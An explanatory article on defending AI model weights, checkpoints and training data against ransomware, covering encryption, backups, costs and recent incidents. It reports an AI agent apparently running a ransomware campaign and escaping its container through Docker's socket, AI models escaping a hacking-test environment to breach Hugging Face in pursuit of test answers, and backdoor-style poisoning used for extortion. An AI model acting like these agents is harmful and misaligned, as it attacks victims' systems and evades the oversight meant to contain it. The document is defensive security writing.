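# Protecting AI model weights and checkpoints from ransomware before, during and after an attack

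## What is ransomware, and what can it hold hostage in an AI system?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organization's data, making it unreadable without a secret key, so that attackers can demand payment for restoring access. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar definition and adds that attackers may also steal the data and demand a second payment for not disclosing it. Ransomware played a part in 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches covered by Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

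The familiar targets of ransomware are documents and databases, but an organization that runs AI also has trained models on its disks. A trained model is stored as one or more large files of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine what the model outputs for a given input. An organization that loses these files loses the model, even if its servers still work. Since July 2026, at least one ransomware strain, ENCFORGE, has had many model file types on its target list.

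### How an attack runs

Sources differ on how attackers most often get in. Across all the breaches in its data, Verizon ranks exploited software vulnerabilities first at 31%, with stolen credentials at 13%. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware, ranks malicious email first (26%), followed by phishing (24%) and compromised credentials (23%), with exploited vulnerabilities at 18%. The two sources cover different populations, and the Sophos figures rely on what victims think happened. Neither ranking is a good reason to defend against one method and neglect the others.

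Ransomware operators don't have to break in themselves. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes brokers who package and sell stolen credentials, so operators can buy access and concentrate on moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. AI teams can make access easier by leaving credentials exposed. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* draws on authorized test attacks for IBM's clients, and one scenario depends on a data scientist's notebook (a document that mixes code and results) that contains the password to the company's model-tracking server in plain text.

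The malware then encrypts the files, which requires two kinds of cipher. A symmetric cipher such as AES uses the same key to lock and unlock data. It is fast enough for very large files, but if the key is inside the malware, the victim's analysts can find it. Young and Yung write in *Cryptovirology*, published in Communications of the ACM, that an early extortion program called the AIDS Trojan failed for this reason. Their 1996 design fixed the flaw by adding public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock data with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. Public-key ciphers are too slow for bulk data, so the malware uses one only to encrypt the symmetric key that locks the files.

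The malware generates a random symmetric key on the victim's machine, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the attacker's public key, and erases the unencrypted key. A ransom note explains how to pay. If the victim pays and the attacker honors the deal, the attacker decrypts the file key and sends it back. *Detecting Avalanche Effect in Adversarial Settings* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes modern strains that add a freshly generated public key between the one built into the malware and the key that encrypts the files.

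Unless the attacker has made a mistake in the cryptography, the victim cannot decrypt the files without the attacker's private key. An analyst who takes the malware apart will find only the public key, which can encrypt files but not decrypt them. The defender can stop the encryption while it is running or keep another copy of the files. Young and Yung similarly recommended diligent backups and searching for encryption code in places where it does not belong.

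*DEFEAT* (2026), a paper on early detection, describes four steps in encrypting a single file. The malware opens the file, reads it, writes the encrypted content to memory or to a new file, and then overwrites or deletes the original. The original is still there until that last step. Large files slow the process down, so many strains use intermittent encryption, encrypting only parts of a file, which is faster and harder to notice. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) reproduces the common patterns: encrypting only the start of the file, encrypting regularly spaced blocks, combining the two, or varying the method by file size and type.

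In the Sophos survey, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks. Of the victims whose data was encrypted, 48% paid and 66% recovered from backups, so at least 14% did both. Verizon, which counts differently, found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay.

### What an AI system has to lose

Min and Kwak (2026) argue that ransomware protection for AI systems should cover more than the usual data and executable code. They add model parameters and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training), the pipelines that train and run the model, the filters that enforce safety policy, and the development environment. *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems* is the one paper that proposes a whole protection lifecycle for AI. Recovery depends most on what the owner can do if no copy survives.

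| Asset | What it is | If every copy the owner holds is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Weights that someone else trained and published | Download again, if the publisher still offers that version |
| The owner's trained or fine-tuned weights | The product of the owner's data and computing time | Retrain, and get a similar model rather than the same one |
| Checkpoint with optimizer state | Weights plus the working memory of the training process | Start the run again |
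| Public training data | Text, images or records from open sources | Download again and repeat the cleaning |
| Private training data | Customer records, expert labels, user feedback | Often irreplaceable |
| Vector index | A searchable store of numerical summaries of documents, from which a model looks things up | Rebuild from the documents, if those survive |
| Pipeline code | Scripts that prepare data, train the model and serve it | Fetch from an outside code repository, or rewrite |
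| Safety filters and configuration | Rules, thresholds and standing instructions that constrain the model | Rewrite and retest |

A weight file can be copied like any other file, and a copy that the attacker could not reach restores the identical model. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the report by the security company Sysdig that documented ENCFORGE, therefore overstates the problem when it calls a trained model the one thing an organization can't simply restore. The report is more convincing about recovery without such a copy, because the assets depend on each other. An owner who has lost both the fine-tuned weights and the data behind them has to go back to a base model and reconstruct the dataset before training can start. A vector index likewise can't be rebuilt until its documents are recovered. Clark notes that training data commonly sits on the same host as the model, where one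 attack can encrypt both.

Private data, such as last year's user feedback, is usually the part that can't be replaced, because an owner who still has the data and code can retrain the weights with enough computing time. But an owner who has had to delete the training data, for legal reasons for example, can't retrain them, and the weights are then all that remains of that data.

The filters and configuration are easy to overlook because they are only a few kilobytes, which also makes them easy to back up. Min and Kwak point out that an attacker who corrupts a safety filter can change what the system does without causing a visible outage. Such a change is harder to notice than a missing file.

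These items are also spread across different places. Hawkins describes four places to look in a training environment: the notebooks, the rented cloud machines that do the computing, the storage for each training run's output, and the registry that tracks which model version is fit for production. A backup plan that covers only the registry misses most of the items in the table above.

### Four kinds of harm

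An attacker with access to these files can do four different things to their owner.

- **Locking** makes the files unreadable while the attacker keeps a key that would reverse it.
- **Destruction** makes them unreadable for good.
- **Theft** copies them, and the attacker threatens to release or sell the copy.
- **Alteration** leaves them readable and changes what they contain. When the attacker then demands money to put things right, this is integrity extortion.

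An attack that locks files can easily end up destroying them. Clark describes an earlier attack by the same operator on a database, in which the attacker never stored the encryption key, so paying a ransom would not have recovered the data. A victim can't tell from a ransom note whether the files are recoverable, so it is sensible to plan as if every locked file has been destroyed.

Unlike the other three threats, alteration may happen without the victim knowing. An attacker could change the training data so that a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in its input, then refuse to reveal the trigger. Min and Kwak argue that full retraining would be the owner's only sure remedy, which gives the attacker leverage. They present this as a way of interpreting known data-poisoning attacks, citing two vendors' explainers and an academic survey. The threat is plausible but less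 well documented than the other three.

The subject here is locking, destruction and alteration. Theft needs different defences, since a perfect backup does nothing to get a stolen copy back.

### How big the files are

The running example is a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers it has learned. At 2 bytes each, a common precision, the weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

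A checkpoint is much larger, because training has to be able to resume from it. Training adjusts each weight a little at a time, following a signal called the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. The optimizer is the procedure that makes the adjustments. The popular Adam optimizer remembers two things for every parameter, a running average of recent gradients and a running average of their squares. Each takes 4 bytes. A full-precision copy of the weight takes another 4, since tiny adjustments would get lost in the 2-byte version. That is 12 bytes on top of the original 2, and *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpoint storage, gives the same total of 14:

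$$70 \times 10^9 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bytes} = 980\ \text{GB}$$

*LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is at least 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. The industry consortium MLCommons, which runs a storage benchmark, lists 912 GB for a checkpoint of a model that size. The two figures probably agree, since 912 binary gigabytes, of 2³⁰ bytes each, equal about 979 ordinary ones. The benchmark divides this checkpoint among 64 processes, about 15 GB each, and damage to any one share leaves the whole checkpoint incomplete.

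Six-sevenths of the checkpoint is therefore data the finished model never uses. An owner who only wants to serve the model needs to save 140 GB, but continuing training requires all 980 GB because, as *LLMTailor* notes, a run that resumes without its optimizer state can suffer large spikes or noisy updates. Intermittent encryption also appeals to attackers because checkpoints are so large. At 1 GB per second, encrypting the full checkpoint takes more than 16 minutes, while encrypting a tenth of it takes less than two.

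### Entropy, divergence, digests and signatures

Four technical ideas come up repeatedly in work on detecting damage to a model and checking a repair.

**Entropy** measures how unpredictable data is. For a file, the usual calculation counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, turns the counts into proportions *p*, and computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a file contains only three byte values, one making up half of it and the other two a quarter each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per byte. The maximum is 8, reached when all 256 values are equally common, and good ciphertext comes very close to it. The calculation ignores order, so a file that counts from 0 to 255 over and over also scores 8, even though it is predictable.

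**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Min and Kwak use it to compare a restored model's outputs with those it gave before the attack. If *P* holds the old probabilities and *Q* the new ones,

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a loan model used to answer a test case with 90% "approve" and 10% "refuse", and after restoration gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. Identical outputs would give zero. With natural logarithms, which many papers use, the result is 0.23. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the old and new probabilities gives a different result, 0.45 bits. It also becomes infinite if the new model gives zero probability to an answer that the old one sometimes gave.

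A **digest** is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size, even 140 GB, into 256 bits. In good cryptographic functions, changing one bit of the input flips each output bit with a probability of one half, which Luo and colleagues call the avalanche effect. Changing a single bit of the weights therefore flips about 128 of the digest's 256 bits. A different digest shows that the file changed, but not whether the change matters.

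Someone who can replace the file can often replace the digest stored beside it. A **signature** deals with this by reversing the way ransomware uses a key pair. The owner signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. An attacker without the private key can alter the file but can't produce a valid signature for the altered version.

### The stages of protection

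Defence follows the order of the attack. The owner prepares by keeping copies that an intruder can't change and recording how the model normally behaves, which can't be done once an attacker has altered the only copy. Monitoring then has to detect the attack, ideally before much of a file is gone. On an alert, the system suspends writes to the protected files and isolates whatever seems to be causing the damage. The owner then restores a clean copy and verifies that the model behaves as it used to before letting it serve users again. Min and Kwak propose a check called BIPS for this verification.

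## Has ransomware been aimed at model files, and what does a loss cost?

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack whose target list included most common AI model file formats. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER and believes that an AI agent (a language model that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) ran the operation. The published evidence shows an attempt to encrypt the files on one machine, but not whether the attempt worked or how many files it locked.

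### The database attack

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) traces the operation to a server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications with language models. Versions before 1.3.0 had a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The Hacker News reported that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5, 2025, so the server's owner had had more than a year to install the fix. CISA has since added two other Langflow flaws to the list, and only version 1.9.1 or later fixes all three.

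Langflow servers attract intruders because they often hold passwords and access keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases. The agent collected these and explored the internal network. It found a file store that still accepted the default administrator password, and listed the contents, which included backups and machine-learning files. Clark reports no damage to these files, but an intruder with an administrator's password can usually delete backups as well as list them.

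The agent's real target was a separate production server with a database and a service that stores settings for other software. The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the settings, and the money might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controls that wallet or the language model had reproduced the address from its training data.

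Clark argues that the attacker was an AI agent, mainly because of what its code looked like and how quickly it changed. The code was full of explanations of why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. After one failed login, a corrected 15-line script arrived within 31 seconds. The attacker also acted on ordinary sentences that someone had planted on the target. This is good evidence that a language model was choosing the steps, but weaker evidence about how closely a person supervised it, because Clark couldn't see the agent's instructions.

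### The return with ENCFORGE

Less than three weeks later, Sysdig reported that the attacker had returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. This time the agent used a compiled program, ENCFORGE, instead of improvised scripts.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types to encrypt. Clark's report names 22 that hold models or related data, including PyTorch and TensorFlow checkpoints, the safetensors format many developers use to publish weights, the GGUF format popular for running models locally, FAISS vector indexes, and Parquet files of training data. ENCFORGE would also lock many ordinary files, such as Apple office documents and stored passwords, so Clark probably goes too far in saying that it is not a general-purpose encryptor adapted for AI.

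Whoever wrote ENCFORGE chose the AI formats deliberately, though. The program has an option for adding file types to the list, and its help text gives two examples: LoRA adapters, which are small files holding the changes that fine-tuning made to a base model, and an older format for model weights. Someone who wasn't thinking about AI systems would be unlikely to have picked those. Min and Kwak had already written in February 2026 that recent ransomware sought out model files. They named no strain, but ENCFORGE is a concrete example.

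ENCFORGE uses intermittent encryption on each file. It first shuts down any program that has the file open, so having weights open in a model server doesn't protect them. If the encryption is interrupted, ENCFORGE can resume without encrypting the same file twice. It also fixes the missing-key problem of the database attack by encrypting the file key with the attacker's public key, so a willing attacker should be able to reverse the damage after payment.

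Langflow was running inside a container, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine. But whoever set up the container had given it access to the controls of Docker, the software that manages containers, and anyone with that access can take over the machine. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE and failed. It then wrote six scripts, each correcting a fault in an earlier one, and had a working escape from the container in 5 minutes and 24 seconds. The final script scanned the machine's files, launched the encryption, and counted the files that now had ENCFORGE's file extension.

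That leaves very little time for a person to step in. At the 1 GB per second assumed earlier, encrypting a tenth of the running example's 980 GB checkpoint would take less than two more minutes.

Clark found no sign that the attacker stole data during this session. ENCFORGE contains no code for sending files over a network, and the attacker had no site for publishing stolen files, so the locked files were the only leverage.

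### How far the evidence goes

Sysdig did not publish how many files were locked. The Hacker News points out that the evidence establishes a live encryption attempt but not how many models or datasets it damaged. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) went further and described the deployment as successful on the second try.

The published account also has a gap. The final script tried to copy ENCFORGE out of the container from where the failed download should have saved it, but Clark doesn't describe a later download that worked. The copy the researchers analyzed came from the attacker's server. Clark may have left out a step, but on the published evidence, it is possible that the script found nothing to copy and no files were encrypted.

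Everything known about ENCFORGE in use comes from this one session, at an organization Sysdig did not name. A label in the attacker's commands suggests a wider campaign, but Sysdig gave no victim count and identified no other target. The Hacker News asked for more detail but had no answer when it published. Wide coverage can make the story look better confirmed than it is. WatchGuard acknowledges in its *Ransomware* entry on JADEPUFFER that most of what is known about the attacker comes from Sysdig's research.

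Sysdig sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But it also published hashes of the program, the attacker's public key and a detection rule, which other researchers can check against their own samples. There is therefore fairly good evidence that ENCFORGE exists and was built with AI files in mind, but only weak evidence that anyone has lost a model to it.

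Sysdig doesn't say in either report whether the Langflow server was a decoy, set up to attract attackers and record what they do. A few details suggest it might have been. Someone had planted text for the agent to read, Clark describes one captured file as being "inside the jail", and the server was still open to the same flaw after Sysdig had written about it. These details aren't proof, since a company can also monitor a real server. Sekoia, another security company, does say that the AI server in one of its studies was a decoy. The intruder there stole credentials and tried to misuse the server's AI agent.

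### What rebuilding a model costs

Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model of the kind a business might use costs about $75,000 to $500,000. This covers renting processors for several training runs and paying the engineers who manage them. Clark doesn't show how the estimate was calculated. It seems to leave out business lost while the model is down, and Clark treats reconstructing lost training data as a further problem. The upper end isn't a firm limit, since the opening of the same report puts the cost of training a single model at upwards of $500,000.

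A rough calculation for the running example gives a sense of where the money goes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 = 4.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

If a processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, the job takes about 292 processor-hours and costs about $875. Twenty such runs would cost $17,500, well below the bottom of Clark's range. More training data would raise the cost in proportion, but for a project of this size most of the estimate has to be engineers' time. This agrees with Clark's remark that the hardware cost of one run is relatively modest.

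Much of that time goes into experiments that find the right data and settings. An owner who still has the data, the code and a record of the settings can rerun only the last experiment, so $75,000 may be too high for them. Clark's range is far too low for an owner who trained the model from scratch, because the same calculation with 15 trillion tokens instead of one billion comes to about $13 million.

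Clark recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots and explains that restoring one takes the organization back to the date of the snapshot. This is right, provided that the attacker couldn't reach the snapshot. Clark's other statements about recovery are hard to reconcile with this advice or with each other. In one place Clark writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped", and in another that encrypted production models "often" cannot be restored.

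Sysdig's range of $75,000 to $500,000 is best understood as the cost of losing a model with no usable copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* presents it as the cost of redoing the work done since the last copy, but that cost should depend on how old the copy is. For example, if a team spends $300,000 on a model, spread evenly over ten weeks, and ransomware strikes on the last day, the team loses the whole $300,000 if it has no copy, but at most $30,000 if it makes weekly copies. If the model is finished and its weights no longer change, a team with one good copy loses only the time it takes to restore it.

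Min and Kwak also argue that AI models make attractive targets because they are expensive to replace, and they use much larger numbers.

| Figure in Min and Kwak's table | Amount | What they cite for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 | Over $100 million | A technology website |
| Training Llama 3 405B | Over $500 million (estimate) | A payments-industry news site |
| Training DeepSeek V3 | About $5.5 million | A Reddit thread |
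| Average ransom demand, 2024 | $5.2 million | A security company's web page |
| Average ransom payment, 2025 | $3.6 million | A trade magazine |
| Average recovery cost, excluding ransom | $1.53 million | A web page of small-business statistics |

Min and Kwak take all three training costs from second-hand sources, although the DeepSeek figure originated with DeepSeek itself. The Llama figure of $500 million looks especially doubtful. The method above gives about $76 million for a training run with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama. Most of the $500 million would therefore have to be something else, such as staff, hardware purchases or failed experiments.

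The comparison would be flawed even with better sources. Meta and DeepSeek have both published the weights of these models, so a company that lost its copy could download another. A company that fine-tunes a public model never paid for the original training and wouldn't have to pay for it after an attack. The ransom averages also cover ransomware in general, not attacks on AI. Min and Kwak make a stronger case when they list costs beyond computing: labeling data, retuning and revalidating the model, renewing regulatory approvals, and keeping the service offline in the meantime. They don't estimate these costs, but for a hospital or a bank the total could easily exceed the computing bill.

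### What attackers stand to gain

A victim who cares only about money should pay a ransom of no more than *p* × *C*, where *C* is the cost of rebuilding and downtime and *p* is the probability that paying gets the files back. With a loss of $300,000 and a 60% chance that the attacker delivers a working key, the limit is $180,000. For the team with weekly copies, it drops to $18,000. In the database attack, the limit was zero because nobody had the key.

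Clark warns that a ransom could cost millions of dollars. That seems high when rebuilding a model costs at most $500,000, and the ENCFORGE ransom note doesn't include a price. A ransom that large is still possible if an hour offline is very expensive or if the attacker locks many models at once. Clark notes that companies often keep several specialized versions of a model on shared storage, where one run of ENCFORGE could encrypt them all.

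An attack that costs almost nothing to carry out can be worthwhile even if the ransom is small. Clark argues that AI agents have replaced the skill an attacker once needed with the cost of running an agent, which is close to zero when the attacker pays with stolen credentials. An agent can also try every old vulnerability on every server it finds. If that is right, an organization with only a modest fine-tuned model may still be worth attacking.

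### Theft

In June 2026 a group called FulcrumSec began leaking files from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which had refused to pay $25 million. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group steals data without encrypting it. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken a 16.7 GB model checkpoint, about 407 MB of biological and chemical training data, and the logs of 113 training runs. Paubox, an email security company, later described a second release, which FulcrumSec said contained 30 AI models and 70 datasets.

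Novo Nordisk has confirmed that intruders gained unauthorized access to a limited number of internal systems and copied clinical-trial data. At the time of the first leak, it had neither confirmed nor denied the theft of AI models. Reuters could not immediately verify the material the group posted, according to TechRepublic's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand*. The theft of the models is therefore a detailed allegation. If it is true, Novo Nordisk presumably still has its own copies but has lost exclusive use of them.

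The $25 million demand also covered drug formulas, source code and patient records, so it doesn't show what the models alone are worth. The case shows why a criminal might prefer stealing files to encrypting them, since stolen files can be sold to other buyers but a decryption key is worth something only to the victim. FulcrumSec claimed that Chinese buyers had shown interest before it decided to release the data for free. According to Lawfare, the group also uses AI to analyze what it has stolen and to justify the size of its demand. That analysis should make it easier to find the valuable files in 1.3 terabytes of data.

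### Alteration

An intruder able to change files on a popular model-sharing site might affect thousands of organizations at once. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for public download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agent reached some internal databases and service credentials. The security company Elastic traces the intrusion to OpenAI models that had escaped from a research environment during a test of their hacking abilities. The models seem to have been seeking the test's answers rather than money. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets' worth of solutions to the test's challenges, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with other public models or datasets.

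Min and Kwak also cite reports of attackers hiding malicious code in model files, so that it runs when someone loads the model. This is a danger to anyone who downloads models, but the attacker is using the altered model to get into the victim's systems, not demanding money to repair it.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of integrity extortion against a model, and Min and Kwak name no victim when they describe the threat. An attacker would have to convince the victim that the model had been altered, and the obvious way to prove it, making the model misbehave on cue, would give the victim an example to study. An owner with a copy from before the intrusion can restore it. The demand has most force against an owner who has no such copy or can't tell which copies are clean. An attacker who has changed nothing could also bluff that owner with the same demand.

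## What must be in place before an attack?

The copies and records needed for recovery have to exist before an attack begins, because there won't be time to make them during one. JADEPUFFER's agent took less than six minutes to build a working escape from its container, while copying the running example's 980 GB checkpoint at 1 GB per second takes more than 16 minutes.

### An inventory

An inventory lists every model, checkpoint and dataset, where each one is, and what the owner would need to rebuild it. Without one, a team can back up regularly and still find after an attack that the backups lack something the model needs. Many organizations would struggle to write this list. Compare the Cloud reports that 42% of respondents to a 2026 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, had limited visibility into the AI tools or models in use.

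Small supporting files are easy to miss. A language model needs its tokenizer, which turns text into the model's numerical input. Weights restored with the wrong tokenizer produce nonsense. A vector index works only with the model that produced its numerical summaries. A LoRA adapter needs the exact base model it modifies, which the publisher may have withdrawn. A private copy of a 70-billion-parameter base model takes only 140 GB.

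Each entry should therefore record the base model, tokenizer, training data, code and settings, along with the accounts that can write to the files and the location of every copy. Min and Kwak would rank the entries by technical importance and economic impact, with checkpoints and fine-tuned weights near the top because they are so expensive to regenerate. Cost shouldn't be the only criterion, because the model shouldn't serve anyone without its safety filter, even if the filter is cheap to rewrite.

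The inventory also helps the owner decide what to delete. Hawkins advises deleting old model files that nobody needs, which leaves less for a thief to steal but also removes copies that the owner might want after an attack. An owner can keep those copies and still leave less to steal from the training system by moving old checkpoints into a protected backup account.

### Fewer ways in

Clark recommends updating Langflow to version 1.3.0 or later, but version 1.9.1 is a better minimum because it also fixes the later flaws. Other software needs patching too. Google Cloud found that a third of the ransomware incidents it analyzed for 2025 began with a confirmed or suspected software vulnerability, most often in common firewalls and VPNs, which give staff remote access to a company network.

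Patching doesn't help against an intruder who logs in with a valid password. In the Sophos survey, 79% of attacks began with the attacker stealing credentials or using ones they already had. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, is a standard defence, but 97% of the victims whose attack began with compromised credentials had it in some form. Sophos suggests that many hadn't turned it on everywhere. Hawkins advises giving staff a separate account for administering machine-learning systems and setting expiry dates on the access tokens they use in scripts.

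The owner should also limit what an intruder can do from inside a compromised tool. JADEPUFFER got out of its container through Docker's control socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. Clark points out that Langflow never needs the socket, so the simplest fix is to not give Langflow access to it. If another tool needs the socket, a proxy can pass on only the commands that tool uses.

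Clark also recommends running Langflow without administrator rights and blocking programs from running in folders that Langflow can write to. The block would not have stopped the agent's escape scripts, because it applies to program files and Python reads a script as text. Keeping AI providers' access keys out of Langflow, as Clark also advises, would have limited the damage, because the agent collected such keys in its first attack.

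Ransomware can encrypt only the files it can write to. A server that answers users' questions needs to read the weights but not change them, and a training job needs to add new checkpoints but not change old ones. Permissions on a machine's own disk are little use once an attacker controls the whole machine, as JADEPUFFER's agent did. Permissions work better if the weights are on a separate storage server that accepts only read requests from that machine.

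Permissions also have to cover the storage underneath a model registry. In one of Hawkins's test attacks, a stolen Amazon cloud key was enough to replace a registered model with a malicious one. The key had read-only access to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, but full access to the storage where SageMaker kept its files, so strict controls on the registry did not prevent the attack.

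A model file can let an attacker in. Pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects, stores an object's data together with instructions for rebuilding it. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, and they can start any program, including ransomware. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites an estimate that about 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle-based formats. Hugging Face scanned for malicious pickle files and labelled them unsafe, but still let people download them.

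The safetensors format avoids this danger because it holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Converting an old pickle file usually means loading it first, so the conversion needs protection too. Gilkarov and Dubin built a loader that allows only approved function calls and can save the result as a safetensors file. They report that it disarmed every attack they tested. Ransomware can still encrypt safetensors files, which are on ENCFORGE's target list.

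### Copies that an intruder cannot change

Some intruders will get in anyway, and recovery then depends on copies they can't reach or can't alter. The two main ways to make such a copy are write-once storage and offline storage. Both work much better if the backups have their own credentials.

**Write-once storage** attaches a date to each file and prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting the file until then. The best-known version is Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 cloud storage that other suppliers also offer. If someone uploads a new file under the same name, the service keeps the locked one as an earlier version. *Ransomware-Proof Backup*, a guide from the storage company Scality, explains that this is safer than a rule in the backup software because the storage system enforces the lock, so an intruder who takes over the backup software still can't remove it.

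Scality also says the lock holds even against administrators, but that depends on the settings. Amazon offers a governance mode, in which accounts with a special permission can lift the lock, and a compliance mode, in which no account can. Even in compliance mode, closing the Amazon account deletes the data. An intruder may also be able to delete the key the cloud service uses to encrypt the files, which leaves the locked copies intact but unreadable. The owner therefore has to protect the account and the key as well as the files.

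Cloud storage without a lock is much easier to attack. Some services let whoever uploads a file choose its encryption key, so an intruder with stolen credentials can replace each file with a version that only the intruder can decrypt. In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported such attacks on Amazon customers. The attacker did not need to run malware on the victims' machines. Locked earlier versions of the files would have survived these attacks.

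A lock also preserves any files that were already damaged when they were backed up. Cohesity (2026), another backup company, ran ransomware in a laboratory and found that some backup jobs failed at once while others finished unharmed. It was most worried by the jobs that reported success after saving files the ransomware had already encrypted or corrupted. A team that checks only whether its backups completed would not notice the damage.

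**Offline storage** has no connection to the production network, so an intruder on that network can't send it commands. Scality describes teams copying datasets and models onto portable storage and moving it to another site, since sending petabytes over a network may be impractical. The copy is vulnerable while it is connected for an update, and it becomes outdated between updates. Offline storage therefore works well for finished models and private training data, which change slowly, but is a poor choice for checkpoints from a run in progress.

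**Separate credentials** keep one stolen password from opening both the live system and its backups. Hackread's *How To Build Ransomware-Resilient AI Data Pipelines* describes a hypothetical company whose cleanup script can delete files everywhere, so an attacker who takes over the script can erase every backup within minutes. The article recommends a "bunker" account that only holds backups. Scality adds that a training system should be able to write checkpoints but never delete backups or change how long the storage keeps them.

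The separation has to include the systems that control logins and servers. If staff log in to the bunker account through the company's usual directory, an intruder who controls the directory can log in too. If the backup server is a virtual machine, an intruder who controls the virtualization software can delete its disks, even if the backups on them are locked. Google Cloud saw attackers target virtualization systems in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions it responded to in 2025, up from 29% in 2024.

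### How often attackers reach the backups

The most widely quoted figures come from Veeam, which sells backup software and so has an interest in them. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Veeam's research found 89% of ransomware attacks in the past year had targeted the victim's backups. In those attacks, attackers modified or deleted a third of the backup repositories. Multiplying the two figures suggests that attackers damaged roughly 30% of repositories across all attacks, which is serious but much less alarming than 89%.

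Sophos didn't ask about attacks on backups, but its results fit this estimate fairly well. It found that 66% of victims recovered encrypted data from backups, up from 54% in its 2025 report. It seems that most attackers try to destroy the backups, but most victims still have something to restore.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that ransomware operators have shifted their main objective from stealing data to preventing recovery, by attacking backups, login services and virtualization systems. They still appear to steal data as well. Google Cloud suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it analyzed for 2025, up from 57% the year before.

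None of these figures is specific to AI systems. Model files could be better or worse protected than average. There is some reason to expect worse, because checkpoints are so large that teams are tempted to leave them out of the normal backups.

### How many checkpoints to keep

Suppose a training run for the running example saves a full checkpoint every two hours, or 12 a day. Keeping them all for 30 days takes

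$$12 \times 980\ \text{GB} = 11{,}760\ \text{GB} \approx 11.8\ \text{TB per day}$$

$$30 \times 11.76\ \text{TB} \approx 353\ \text{TB}$$

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, that costs about $7,056 a month.

For this money, the owner gets a choice of recovery points. If ransomware encrypts the live files at noon and the newest protected copy dates from 10:30, the run loses 90 minutes of work. But if an intruder began altering the training data ten days ago, every checkpoint since then is suspect, and the owner has to go back to the last one before the alteration. Mandiant puts the median time that intruders go undetected at 14 days. That figure covers all kinds of intrusion, and long-running espionage pushed it up, so a 30-day window is probably enough for most ransomware, though not for a patient attacker who alters a model and waits longer than that.

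The owner can space old checkpoints further apart than recent ones. The table compares four schedules that all reach back 30 days.

| Schedule | Checkpoints kept | Storage | Monthly cost | Most training lost before the damage began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint for 30 days | 360 | 353 TB | $7,056 | 2 hours |
| Every checkpoint for 7 days, then one a day | 107 | 105 TB | $2,097 | 2 hours if the damage is under a week old, otherwise 1 day |
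| Every checkpoint for 2 days, then one a day | 52 | 51 TB | $1,019 | 2 hours if the damage is under two days old, otherwise 1 day |
| One checkpoint a day | 30 | 29 TB | $588 | 1 day |

The best backup schedule depends on what an hour of training costs. A large run on 2,048 processors at $3 an hour each costs $6,144 an hour. Restoring from daily copies instead of two-hourly ones loses an average of 11 more hours of training, or about $67,600. Keeping every checkpoint for 30 days costs $4,959 a month more than thinning them out after a week, so it pays only if the chance of needing a copy more than a week old is above about 7% in any month. Few owners face a risk that high. For a fine-tuning job on eight processors, the same 11 hours cost only $264, so one copy a day is enough.

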